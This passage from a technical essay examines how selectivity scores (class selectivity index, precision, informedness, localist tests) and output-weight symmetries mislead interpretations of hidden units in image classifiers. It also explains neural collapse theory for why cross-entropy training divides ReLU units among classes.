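The top-ten lists depend on the median, which is not itself a selectivity score. Unit 1 has a median of 0 on class A, so it would not be on any list, and neither would a unit that detects only barred sevens. This avoids the mistake of the index, which gives Unit 1 a perfect score. However, the median changes abruptly when a unit responds to about half of a class. If Unit 1 responded to 49 per cent of class A, its median would still be 0. At 51 per cent its median would be 10, although its mean would rise only from 4.9 to 5.1.

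The median is more misleading for Unit 2. If the cutoffs for the lists were all below 9, this unit would be on all ten lists and would count as fully shared, although it identifies class A perfectly. The same limitation applies to the two hidden units that appeared on every list in the large-target network of Elfwing and colleagues. Their medians show that both units are very active on all ten digits, but not whether either is reliably more active on one digit than on the others. Checking that would require the full set of activations.

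### Thousands of units in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the scores on units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They ran it on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 233 feature maps in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 hidden units in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

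No hidden unit passed the strict localist test. An earlier conference version, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* by Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), gives the averages for each layer but calculates precision over the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

| Layer | Mean index | Mean precision | Mean recall at perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|
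| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.096 | below 0.0025 |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.121 | below 0.0025 |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.154 | below 0.0025 |

In fc7, 1,487 units, two thirds of those tested, had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The number of classes explains much of this gap. By the formula above, a unit that responded equally to about 83 of the 1,000 classes, and only to those, would have an index of 0.85. Gale and colleagues also computed the index for each unit's second-best class, and it averaged 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83 in the three layers, nearly as high as for the best class. One unit in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14 per cent. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11.

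The scores were only weakly related across units. Precision had a correlation of 0.38 with the index and 0.30 with recall at 95 per cent precision. All the other correlations were between 0.09 and 0.15, including 0.14 between the index and maximum informedness. Someone who selected the most class-specific units with one score would therefore get a quite different set with another.

Even units that scored high on both the index and precision did poorly on the stricter scores. Unit 1199 in fc6 had an index of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies. By the criterion of Zhou and colleagues, this is a Monarch detector. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarch photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The rest were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. The highest recall at perfect precision for any hidden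 unit was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that also favours Monarchs. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch photographs did.

Unit 1199 looks better when judged by the median. Its activation is zero for only about 6 per cent of Monarchs, so its median for Monarchs must be above zero. Its median over all images is zero because more than 80 per cent of them do not activate it. The unit resembles the hypothetical Unit 1 but is much better. It responds at least a little to nearly all Monarchs, but strongly only to some.

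Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximization, in which an image generator produces pictures that drive a unit's activation as high as possible. They showed 333 volunteers panels of 100 such pictures and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for 59 per cent of output units, but for only 4 per cent of conv5 units and 3 per cent of fc6 units.

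When viewers did see a common object in the pictures for a hidden unit, it was usually not the class with the highest index. The two matched for none of these units in conv5 and for 19 per cent in fc6, compared with 95 per cent in the output layer. For one conv5 unit, every viewer saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its index was highest for monitors.

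### Checking the supposed bus detectors

AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues also examined VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two later and deeper ones. They started from units that Zhou and colleagues had used Network Dissection to label as bus detectors. This method compares the pixels where a unit's feature map is active with the pixels that annotators marked as showing a concept. It counts the unit as a detector if the shared area is more than 4 per cent of the combined area.

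Gale and colleagues tested all 49 of these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were labelled as school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. Seven units came from a VGG-16 and 17 from a GoogLeNet, both trained to classify scenes, and the other 25 came from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Every unit had a higher mean activation on buses than on other images, but none had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and many had fewer than ten. In the ImageNet GoogLeNet, the unit with the best pixel overlap had no buses among its top 100 images.

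These results weaken the case for calling the units "detectors", but some units are still strongly associated with buses. One VGG-16 unit had a mean activation of 158 on buses and 15 on other images, and 53 of its top 100 images were buses. Buses make up 0.3 per cent of the photographs, so they are more than 170 times as common among its top images as in the whole set. More than 53 of the top images may show buses, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, and a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as an error even if it had a bus in the background.

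### Do precision and the index overstate selectivity?

Gale and colleagues conclude that precision and the index both give misleadingly high estimates of selectivity, and that deep image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that the standard for calling a unit an object detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that one reasonable standard is to require a threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, but the Monarch units do not meet even this standard.

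Their case against the index is strong when the network has many classes or its units are inactive on most images. Their case against precision is weaker, because much of the problem comes from looking at so few images. Leavitt and Morcos used a cutoff equal to the number of test images per class. Unit 1 has a precision of 1 over its top 60 images, but it is active on only 100, so with a cutoff of 1,000 the other 900 places go to images with zero activation. If we choose these at random, Unit 1's precision falls to about 0.18, while Unit 2's stays at 1. A longer list corrects most of the overstatement.

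The hidden unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also favours Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above its best threshold are not Monarchs, but this figure must be slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9 per cent of the other images, or about 65,000, can be above the threshold. Since there are 1,241 Monarchs, at most about 98 per cent of the images above the threshold can be false alarms.

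Most of these false alarms occur because Monarchs are rare, at one image in 581. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease with a fairly accurate test, most positive results are wrong. If a unit had the same recall and specificity in a dataset with ten equal classes, fewer than half of the images above its threshold would be false alarms. A high share of false alarms in ImageNet therefore shows that a unit cannot identify Monarchs by itself, but not that it responds to most images. The figure is also not comparable with results from MNIST.

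Informedness has the opposite weakness, since it can be too high when a class is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for any score that measures how well a label describes a unit. One removes half of the correct labels at random, and the other adds wrong ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Scores based only on the most activating images failed, and so did the difference between the mean activations with and without the label, which is the numerator of the index. They did not highlight informedness, but it would probably do poorly on the first test. If we removed the label from half the Monarchs, the specificity of a Monarch unit would fall by less than 0.001 and its recall would hardly change.

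The strict scores have a problem too, as Gale and colleagues pointed out in the conference version. They can be low even for units trained to respond to one class. AlexNet has one such output unit for each class, and before the softmax, these units' recall at perfect precision averages only about 5 per cent. The goldfinch unit scores 8.4 per cent, although nearly all goldfinches activate it more than most other images do. After the softmax, the same unit scores 95.2 per cent.

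This jump probably occurs because a photograph of a similar bird can score high for goldfinch as long as it scores even higher for the correct class. The softmax then compares the scores and reduces the probability of goldfinch to almost zero. So even a unit that exists only to represent one class can fail the strict test, which makes a hidden unit's failure poor evidence that it is shared.

### Does a useful score have to identify detectors?

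Leavitt and Morcos use the index for a different purpose, to measure whether a network's units become more or less selective on average, without claiming that any one of them detects a class. They chose it because it resembles many other measures and is easy to compute. It is also differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in each weight would change it, as a training penalty requires. They acknowledge that the index measures information imperfectly, and that a unit that responds to just ten images of cats and no other images would have an index of 1. When they checked their results against precision scores, the two measures mostly moved together, except in one network when they pushed selectivity very high.

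They also object that recall at perfect precision mixes up a unit's selectivity with the network's accuracy. This is partly true of how Gale and colleagues computed it, because they left out every image the network got wrong. A less accurate network would lose more of its difficult images, which could make its units look more selective. But the definition doesn't require leaving out any images, so the score could also be computed on all of them.

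Martin, who also worked on the AlexNet study, agrees that selectivity is better treated as a matter of degree. He points out that the cutoffs for special units have been arbitrary. Bowers and his colleagues, for example, called a unit localist if its lowest activation for the class exceeded its highest for anything else by more than 0.5 in one paper, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. If detectors were a separate population, we would expect the scores to form two groups with few units in between. Martin scored 9,547 hidden units in 78 small networks and found no sign of such a division at the usual cutoffs.

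The number of units that count as detectors depends heavily on the cutoff. Of 3,529 units scored in MNIST networks, 1,403 had a precision above 0.75, which would make 40 per cent of them detectors. Only six passed the strict localist test, and none had a gap above 0.5. These networks were small and classified only 86 per cent of the test digits correctly on average, so the numbers may not apply to better networks, but the scores would probably still disagree.

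However, Martin's results also cast doubt on whether a score that is useful on average puts networks in the right order. He compared the MNIST networks with networks trained to distinguish three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. Average informedness was 0.96 for irises and 0.68 for digits, and precision was also higher for irises, but the index was lower for irises (0.76) than for digits (0.81). Informedness was also lower in larger networks, while size had no significant effect on the index or precision. Morcos and colleagues found a similar conflict on CIFAR-10, where batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the index of feature maps but raised their mutual information.

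The index is therefore most defensible as a graded measure when comparing networks with the same classes, the same activation function and a similar share of images that leave units inactive. Even then, a change in the index may reflect a change in how often units are active. Reporting the share of images that activate each unit would help rule this out.

### Which score answers which question?

Precision is suited to finding out what a very high activation indicates. Researchers still rely on the images that activate a unit most for this, although they now often have a model judge them. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge from these images whether a unit responds to a single coherent visual feature. The result applies only to the top of the unit's activation range. Determining whether a unit responds to a class as a whole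 requires its recall at a stated threshold, or its median.

Maximum informedness is better for judging whether one unit can separate a class from everything else, if the classes are about equally common. The F1 score is safer when the class is rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low, and it passed both tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. For example, unit 1199 in AlexNet, with a threshold just below its top 60 images, has a precision of 0.98 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1 score is only 0.09. The strict localist test only checks whether a unit meets the most demanding definition of a unit for one class.

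None of these scores is designed for shared units. A low informedness could mean that a unit separates several classes from the rest, like Unit 3, or that it carries no information about the class. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. With ten equal classes and two bins, a unit that only separates one class from the other nine can provide at most 0.47 bits, so any unit that provides more must also distinguish between some of those nine. Computing both scores for every hidden unit in the softmax and large-target networks would show how many units separate one digit from the rest, how many separate several, and how many separate none. This count would include the 1,900 or more units in each network that are not on any top-ten list.

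## How should output weights be read together with activations?

The raw size of a hidden unit's activations or output weights can be misleading, because both can change greatly without affecting any of the network's decisions. For example, scaling a unit's activations up and its output weights down by the same factor leaves every decision unchanged, as does adding the same number to all of its output weights.

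### Larger activations, smaller output weights

If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, its total $z$ becomes ten times as large on every image, and so does its activation, because $\max(0, 10z) = 10\max(0, z)$. Dividing its output weights by ten then leaves every product of activation and output weight unchanged, so the class scores don't change either. This rescaling works with any positive factor, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines it for any hidden unit in a ReLU network.

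The top-ten lists can change even when the network's function does not. In the invented example with lists of two, unit B had medians of 6, 1 and 0 on threes, fives and eights, and was only on the list for three. Unit C was on the lists for five and eight. If we multiply B's activations by ten, its medians become 60, 10 and 0, which puts it at the top of the list for five and pushes C off. B is now on two lists and C on one, so B is labeled shared and C class-specific, the reverse of before.

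This change does not affect measures that compare a unit's activations only with each other. The class with the highest median activation stays the same, and so does the unit's class selectivity index, because the factor of ten cancels. Precision and maximum informedness also stay the same, since they depend only on how the images rank by activation.

For the SiLU, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that no factor other than 1 keeps a unit's contribution exactly the same. If a SiLU unit's total is 1, its activation is 0.73. Multiplying the total by ten and dividing the resulting activation by ten gives 1.00, so the unit's contribution rises by more than a third. At a total of 5, the contribution rises by less than 1 per cent. For any factor above 1, the discrepancy is at most 0.28 times the original output weight, which is negligible for a unit with activations in the hundreds.

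Raw output weights are hard to compare between networks, as the digit networks of Elfwing and colleagues show. The softmax network's output weights span a range about ten times as wide as the large-target network's. But the large-target network produces scores in the thousands, while the softmax network's correct class led by less than 10 on about 12 per cent of training images. The large-target network's hidden units almost certainly have much larger activations, so a small output weight there may matter more than a large one in the softmax network.

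Within one network, training makes the scales less arbitrary than the tenfold example suggests. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics* that if training takes very small steps, the sum of a ReLU unit's squared incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of its squared output weights, stays constant. If all these weights start small, the two sums stay close, so units with large activations tend to have large output weights too.

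Different sets of weights can make a network compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, the set with the smallest total squared weights represents each feature in proportion to its contribution to the function. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks in this direction. A top-ten list is therefore more informative for a ReLU network trained with weight decay than for one with arbitrary scales.

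Rescaling a unit's weights in a way that leaves the network's predictions unchanged can still affect what the unit learns if training continues. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, analysed eight ReLU units that start with the same direction and the same contribution and have to learn a single feature. If all eight have the same ratio of output weight to incoming weights, each ends up supplying an eighth of the feature. If one unit starts with a large output weight relative to its incoming weights and the other seven start with relatively small ones, that unit learns the whole feature and the contributions of the rest vanish. The network's initial and final predictions are the same in both cases.

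### Adding the same number to every output weight

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If we add 2 to all of a unit's output weights, every score rises by twice the unit's activation and no probability changes. With three classes, output weights of (3, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 0) therefore give identical probabilities, although the first set looks shared and the second class-specific. Centring removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average of a unit's output weights from each of them, which turns both sets into (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). We should always centre a unit's output weights before calling them shared.

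Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They took the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied their sum by ten, and added the result to every class score, which left the probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image on which a class score depends, then highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. When they applied Grad-CAM to the probabilities instead of the scores, the heatmaps were the same as before the change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already concluded that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own", because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't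 change the probabilities.

Lerma and Lucas altered their network by hand. Ordinary softmax training is unlikely to produce output weights like (3, 2, 2), because the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight from unit $k$ to class $j$ is

$$a_k\,(p_j - t_j),$$

where $t_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities $p_j$ add up to 1 and so do the $t_j$, which means that the gradients for a unit's output weights add up to zero. A step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of these weights unchanged, as Kunin and colleagues also note. Initial weights are usually small and random, so their average is close to zero and stays there. Weight decay brings it even closer. Centring should thus make little difference in most softmax networks, though optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight can break this rule.

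Squared error does not have this symmetry. Suppose a hidden unit in the large-target network has an activation of 100 on some image, and we add 1 to each of its output weights. All ten scores rise by 100, so the same class still wins. But if the correct score was 2,000, it is now 2,100, which adds $100^2/2{,}000 = 5$ to a squared error that was almost zero. Training therefore affects the average of a unit's output weights, even though this average does not affect which class wins.

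In the large-target network, the part that all scores have in common is large. The correct score was close to 2,000 on average and the highest wrong score about −1,200, so the average of all ten scores cannot have been above about

$$\frac{2{,}000 + 9 \times (-1{,}200)}{10} = -880.$$

Something in the network lowers all ten scores by hundreds of points. If hidden units do this, their output weights will have a large negative average, which would make the colour plots of those weights harder to interpret. Elfwing and colleagues saw more shared structure in the plots for the large-target network, but its weights may not have been centred, whereas the softmax network's weights were probably close to centred. Part of the visible sharing could then be a common component that does not affect the decision. Plotting centred weights for both networks would show how much of the difference remains.

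### A score that survives both changes

A simple score combines the two measurements. Let $m_{kj}$ be the median activation of hidden unit $k$ on images of class $j$, and let $\bar v_k$ be the average of its output weights. Then

$$r_{kj} = m_{kj}\,(v_{kj} - \bar v_k).$$

Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies the first factor and divides the second by the same number, and centring removes any common shift. The score estimates how much the unit raises the output for class $j$, relative to the average class, on a typical image of class $j$. It is negative if the unit lowers that output relative to the average class. The following invented example has three classes.

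| Hidden unit | Medians on three, five, eight | Output weights | Centred output weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific | 6, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Shared by two classes | 0, 6, 6 | 1, 4, 4 | −2, 1, 1 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Active for all, equal weights | 9, 9, 9 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

On a typical image, the last unit adds 45 (its median activation times its output weight) to all three class scores, so it cannot affect which class wins. Without centring, it would still look the most important and be on every list.

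This score is only an illustration, but researchers have used similar ones. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) wanted to find which features an ImageNet classifier used for each class, so that people could check whether those features belonged to the object or only to its surroundings. For each class, they multiplied the mean activation of each of the 2,048 features in the network's last hidden layer by its output weight to that class, and kept the five features with the highest products. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) uses the same formula. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) arranges average contributions in a table of features by classes. None of these formulas centres the weights, which probably matters little for an ordinary softmax classifier but could matter a lot for a network trained with squared error.

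The mean also has an advantage over the median. If we multiply each unit's mean activation on a class by its output weight to that class, sum the products and add the bias, we get exactly the average score for the class, whereas medians do not add up in this way.

Centring compares each class with the average class, but often only two classes are plausible. If those are a four and a nine, the relevant quantity is the difference between a unit's output weights to them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested this idea on a classifier of bird species, using heatmaps that subtracted the evidence for the other classes and gave more weight to the more probable ones. On images with two plausible species, the second species' share of the pair's combined probability averaged 0.29. It rose to 0.76 when they blurred everything except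 the regions that favoured the second species, but only to 0.46 when they used ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps. Subtracting a plain average over the other classes hardly changed the heatmaps.

Duplicate units create another difficulty. Replacing a hidden unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original output weights, leaves the network's function unchanged for any activation function. The copies can crowd other units off a top-ten list. The score has the opposite problem, because each copy gets only a tenth of the original score and might look unimportant. Adding up the scores of units with nearly identical activations would solve this.

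### What are the always-active units?

Two hidden units in the large-target network were on all ten top-ten lists. At least three explanations are possible.

Highly active units might act as a bias, with activations that hardly vary from image to image. Each class already has its own bias, but a highly active unit can shift the class's score much faster during training. The gradient for an output weight is the unit's activation times the gradient for the bias, and the activation also multiplies the weight's effect on the score. With the same learning rate, a unit with a constant activation of 50 therefore moves the score 2,500 times as far in one step as the bias does. Such units would be a natural way to push all ten scores down by hundreds of points.

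They might instead measure the amount of ink. A unit with equal positive incoming weights from all pixels activates more for thick strokes than for thin ones. In the large-target network, where the correct score should be 2,000 however thick the strokes are, such a unit could correct for thickness by lowering all scores when there is more ink. This correction is less useful in a softmax network, because raising or lowering all scores equally does not change its error.

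The remaining possibility is a real shared feature, such as a curve detector whose activation varies with the digit's shape and helps separate some digits from others.

The first thing to check is the centred output weights. If all ten, multiplied by the unit's activation, are small compared with the usual gaps between scores, the unit has almost no influence on which class scores highest. It would then be shared by response only. Otherwise, the next thing to check is how the activation varies. A bias unit would have nearly the same activation on all images, while an ink detector's activation would closely follow the sum of the pixel values, even among images of the same digit.

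A further test is to replace the unit's activation on every image with its overall average and count the test errors again. If the number stays at about 127, the unit's variation doesn't matter for the decision. If it rises, one can replace the activation with the value predicted from the amount of ink alone. Any extra errors that remain would point to information about shape. Ablation would be less useful here because setting the activation to zero removes a constant contribution along with any useful variation. Elfwing and colleagues do not report these measurements, so it is unclear whether the two units help the network tell digits apart.

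### Testing clusters of units

A score by itself doesn't show whether a unit provides information that other units lack. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) presents CUTTIE, a statistical procedure for testing this. CUTTIE's developers wanted to know which DNA patterns a network uses to distinguish cell types, but the procedure can be applied to other networks.

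CUTTIE can score a unit by its activation or its relevance. The activation score is the unit's highest activation at any position in the input. The relevance score is calculated separately for each class by tracing the output for that class back to the units that contributed to it. CUTTIE then centres the relevance scores across classes. If the units connect directly to the outputs, centred relevance is the activation times the centred output weight. This is the closest published equivalent of the score above, except that it is calculated for each input instead of using a median for each class.

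The procedure also centres the measured responses that the network is supposed to predict. In the DNA data, predicting the same response for every cell type gave a correlation of 0.94 with the measurements, so without centring, the part common to all cell types would have dominated.

Next, CUTTIE arranges the units of a layer in a tree, grouping units whose scores are strongly correlated. It tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller clusters only within those that pass. To pass, a cluster must provide information about class differences that the rest of the layer does not. The test predicts both the responses and the cluster's scores from the other units, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The thresholds are stricter for smaller clusters, which keeps the chance of any false selection in the layer at about 5 per cent.

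The first test used a network built by hand, so the right answer was known. The inputs were random DNA sequences into which each of 32 short patterns was inserted with a probability of 0.3. Sixteen of the patterns affected the responses for four classes. The network had one detector for each pattern but used only 16 of them, eight for patterns that affected the responses and eight "shortcut" units for patterns that did not.

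Over 200 repetitions, CUTTIE's rate of false selections stayed close to 5 per cent. With 2,000 or more sequences, it found nearly all the right units. Activation scores picked out all 16 units whose patterns mattered, whether or not the network used them, while relevance scores picked out only the eight that the network also used. Choosing the units with the highest average scores included a wrong unit in almost every repetition and found only about half of the right ones. This is a reason for caution about rankings, but not a strong argument against top-ten lists, because the ranking was not done separately for each class and all patterns were equally common in the simulation, so average activation could not have revealed which ones mattered.

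Clusters were most useful when units were nearly redundant. When two patterns that mattered almost always occurred together, CUTTIE needed at least 2,000 sequences to reliably identify their units individually, but it almost always found the pair, even with 200. Correlations also make relevance scores harder to interpret, because a selected unit may not detect a pattern that affects the response. With large samples, CUTTIE selected four shortcut units because their patterns tended to occur with other patterns that did matter, and the network ignored the detectors for those other patterns.

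The researchers then applied CUTTIE, using relevance scores, to a trained convolutional network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. It selected 112 of the 352 units. In the first layer, most selected units were specific to one cell type. In the second to fourth layers, they were often shared by several related types, such as the neural ones. Many also matched DNA patterns that biologists already associate with those cell types, which supports the selection.

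These results describe only the selected units. CUTTIE detects differences between classes, so it would not select a unit that serves all 12 cell types equally, and it may have missed some class-specific units among the other 240. The guarantee against false selections requires test data not used in training. The researchers tested on 18,000 stretches of DNA from two chromosomes that they had also used to choose the best version of the network, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

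## Why does cross-entropy training divide hidden units among classes?

The softmax network of Elfwing and colleagues came close to giving each digit its own hidden units, although the training objective does not require this. Theory developed since 2020 offers an explanation. If training continues long after a classifier gets every training example right, its activations and output weights approach a particular arrangement, which in a ReLU network gives each class a separate set of units.

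### Neural collapse

A network often labels all its training images correctly well before training ends. The weights keep changing because the correct class still has a probability slightly below 1, which keeps the cross-entropy above zero. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) examined this late stage in 480 networks, spanning three architectures and seven image datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. They treated the activations of the last hidden layer as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit.

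Neural collapse is a set of changes observed during training in almost all the networks studied. The points representing images of the same class gather around their mean. The class means become equally far from their overall average and from one another. The output weights for each class align with the direction from that average to the class mean, and the network assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest.

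The arrangement of the means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and arrows from its centre to its corners are 120 degrees apart. With four classes, they form a regular tetrahedron. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two arrows is $-1/(C-1)$, which is −1/2 for three classes and −1/9 for ten. No set of $C$ equally spaced arrows can be further apart.

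### The same triangle with shared units

Neural collapse does not determine which units respond to which class. With three classes, the mean activations form an equilateral triangle, and the definition used by Papyan and colleagues allows any rotation of it. Rotating the triangle changes the units' activations. The following invented example shows the mean activations of three hidden units on threes, fives and eights in two networks.

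| Hidden unit | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each unit responds to one digit in the first network and two in the second. Subtracting each unit's average gives unit A values of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 in the first network and −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in the second. The second network's triangle of class means is the first's reflected through its centre, so both networks show perfect neural collapse. If the output weights equal these centred values, both networks give the correct digit a score of 2/3 and each wrong digit −1/3.

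The two networks produce the same scores, but for each digit the squared activations add up to 1 in the first network and 2 in the second. With ten digits and ten units, the totals would be 1 and 9. A penalty on large activations therefore favours class-specific units.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model*, proved that no arrangement gives a lower penalised loss than dividing the units among classes. They treated activations as free non-negative numbers, ignoring how a network computes them, and minimised the cross-entropy plus penalties on the squared activations and squared output weights. If there are at least as many units as classes and the penalties are not too strong, every best solution gives all images of a class identical activations and makes the class means orthogonal. Two class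 means are orthogonal when their inner product, the sum of their unit-by-unit products, is zero. In the example, the inner product is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

The result also holds when some classes have more training images than others. However, if a class has too few images relative to the strength of the penalties, its mean becomes zero and it gets no units. Dang and colleagues trained three kinds of ReLU network on unbalanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, and the distance from the predicted arrangement fell to small values during training.

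Treating activations as free variables leaves out the images and the training process. A network with one hidden layer cannot produce every possible set of activations from the images, and even if it can produce the best one, training might not find it.

### A theorem for one hidden layer

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, put both back in. They studied a classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, trained with cross-entropy and without any penalty on the weights. Their theorem has three main conditions:

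- The data are orthogonally separable: the inner product of two images is positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they do not.
- The initial weights are very small, and each unit's incoming weights have the same overall length as its output weights.
- Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Larger scores always reduce the cross-entropy a little further, so the weights grow forever. The theorem therefore describes the proportions that they approach. Let $a(x)$ be the list of all hidden activations on image $x$. For every training image of class $j$,

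$$a(x) = q_j\,(u_j \cdot x)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of activation over the hidden units, $u_j$ is a template image and $q_j$ is a positive constant. All images of a class thus produce the same pattern, and they differ only in its strength. This is a looser form of collapse than the one Papyan and colleagues described, in which the images of a class converge on a single point.

The template $u_j$ is the direction that maximizes the smallest inner product with the class's training images. This maximum is the class's margin, and classes with a smaller margin get a larger $q_j$.

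The patterns are also non-negative and orthogonal:

$$d_j \ge 0, \qquad d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

Finally, the output weight from unit $k$ to class $j$ is

$$v_{kj} = \sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}\left(q_j\, d_{jk} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_i q_i\, d_{ik}\right),$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the entry for unit $k$ in the pattern for class $j$. The output weights for a class therefore follow its own pattern minus the average pattern.

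### How training gets there

While the weights are tiny, all scores are close to zero and every class has a probability of about $1/C$. The incoming weights $w_k$ of a hidden unit then change at a rate of approximately

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} \approx \sum_{x\,:\,w_k \cdot x > 0} \left(v_{k,y(x)} - \bar v_k\right) x,$$

where $y(x)$ is the class of image $x$ and $\bar v_k$ is the average of the unit's output weights. The term in brackets is the centred output weight. A unit that slightly favours three in its output weights therefore turns towards the threes that activate it and away from the other digits. Threes then activate it more, which increases its output weight to three. A small initial preference grows through this feedback.

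The condition on the data completes the separation because it gives a three a negative inner product with every other digit. Each step towards a three therefore lowers the unit's total on all the others. Eventually these totals are all negative, and the ReLU outputs zero for those digits. It then passes back no gradient for them either, so they no longer influence the unit.

From then on, the training error is a sum of one term per class, and each term depends only on that class's units. Those units are active on all images of their class, so together they behave like a linear network. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent turns a linear network towards the direction with the largest margin, and Min and colleagues extended this to several classes. In the limit, the incoming weights of a class's units are all multiples of the same template $u_j$, so even two hundred units would be copies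 of one detector at different scales.

### From orthogonal patterns to separate units

An inner product can be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. This is impossible here because ReLU activations are never negative. In

$$\sum_k d_{ik}\,d_{jk} = 0,$$

no term can be below zero, so every term must be exactly zero. No hidden unit can have a positive entry in the patterns of two classes, which means that the classes use disjoint sets of units.

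Each image produces a multiple of its class's pattern, so a unit assigned to threes has zero activation on every training image of any other digit. Its class selectivity index is 1, and it passes the strict localist test that no hidden unit in AlexNet passed.

The output weights follow from the same fact. If unit $k$ serves class $j$, only $d_{jk}$ is above zero, and the formula gives

$$v_{kj} \propto 1 - \frac{1}{C}, \qquad v_{ki} \propto -\frac{1}{C} \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

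With $C$ classes, the positive weight to the unit's own class is $C-1$ times as large in magnitude as the negative weight to each other class. The ratio is 9 to 1 with ten classes and 2 to 1 with three, as in the centred weights of (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) in the earlier example.

The gradient of the cross-entropy explains this ratio. Each image of a three changes an active unit's output weight for digit $j$ in proportion to $t_j - p_j$, the target minus the predicted probability. When all ten probabilities are 0.1, this difference is +0.9 for three and −0.1 for every other digit. If one wrong digit later becomes more probable than the other wrong digits, training lowers its weight more, which keeps the wrong digits level. The best solutions of Dang and colleagues have the same ratio, even if the classes differ in size.

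The softmax network's block-diagonal pattern of output weights roughly agrees with this prediction. A stricter test is the share of total absolute weight that lies inside the blocks. If each unit's weight to its own class is 9 times as large in absolute value as its weight to each of the other nine classes, this share should be half, compared with a tenth if responses and effects were unrelated. Elfwing and colleagues do not report this share, or whether the weights outside the blocks are mostly negative.

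The softmax network had not reached the limit, because 14 units were on two top-ten lists. No unit would be on two lists if every digit had at least ten active units of its own.

### Tests on real images

Min and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on the MNIST digits zero, one and two. They first subtracted the average image from every image. Images of the same digit then mostly had positive inner products and images of different digits mostly had negative ones, so the data nearly met the condition. The initial weights were random, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

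After 50 epochs, the output weights lined up with the three predicted directions. The hidden activations also lay almost entirely in three dimensions. Keeping only the three most important directions of variation gave a relative error of about 61 per cent for the original images but only 0.2 per cent for the activations. This is what we would expect if each digit had one pattern. However, zeros, ones and twos are fairly easy to tell apart, and the experiment left out look-alikes such as four and nine.

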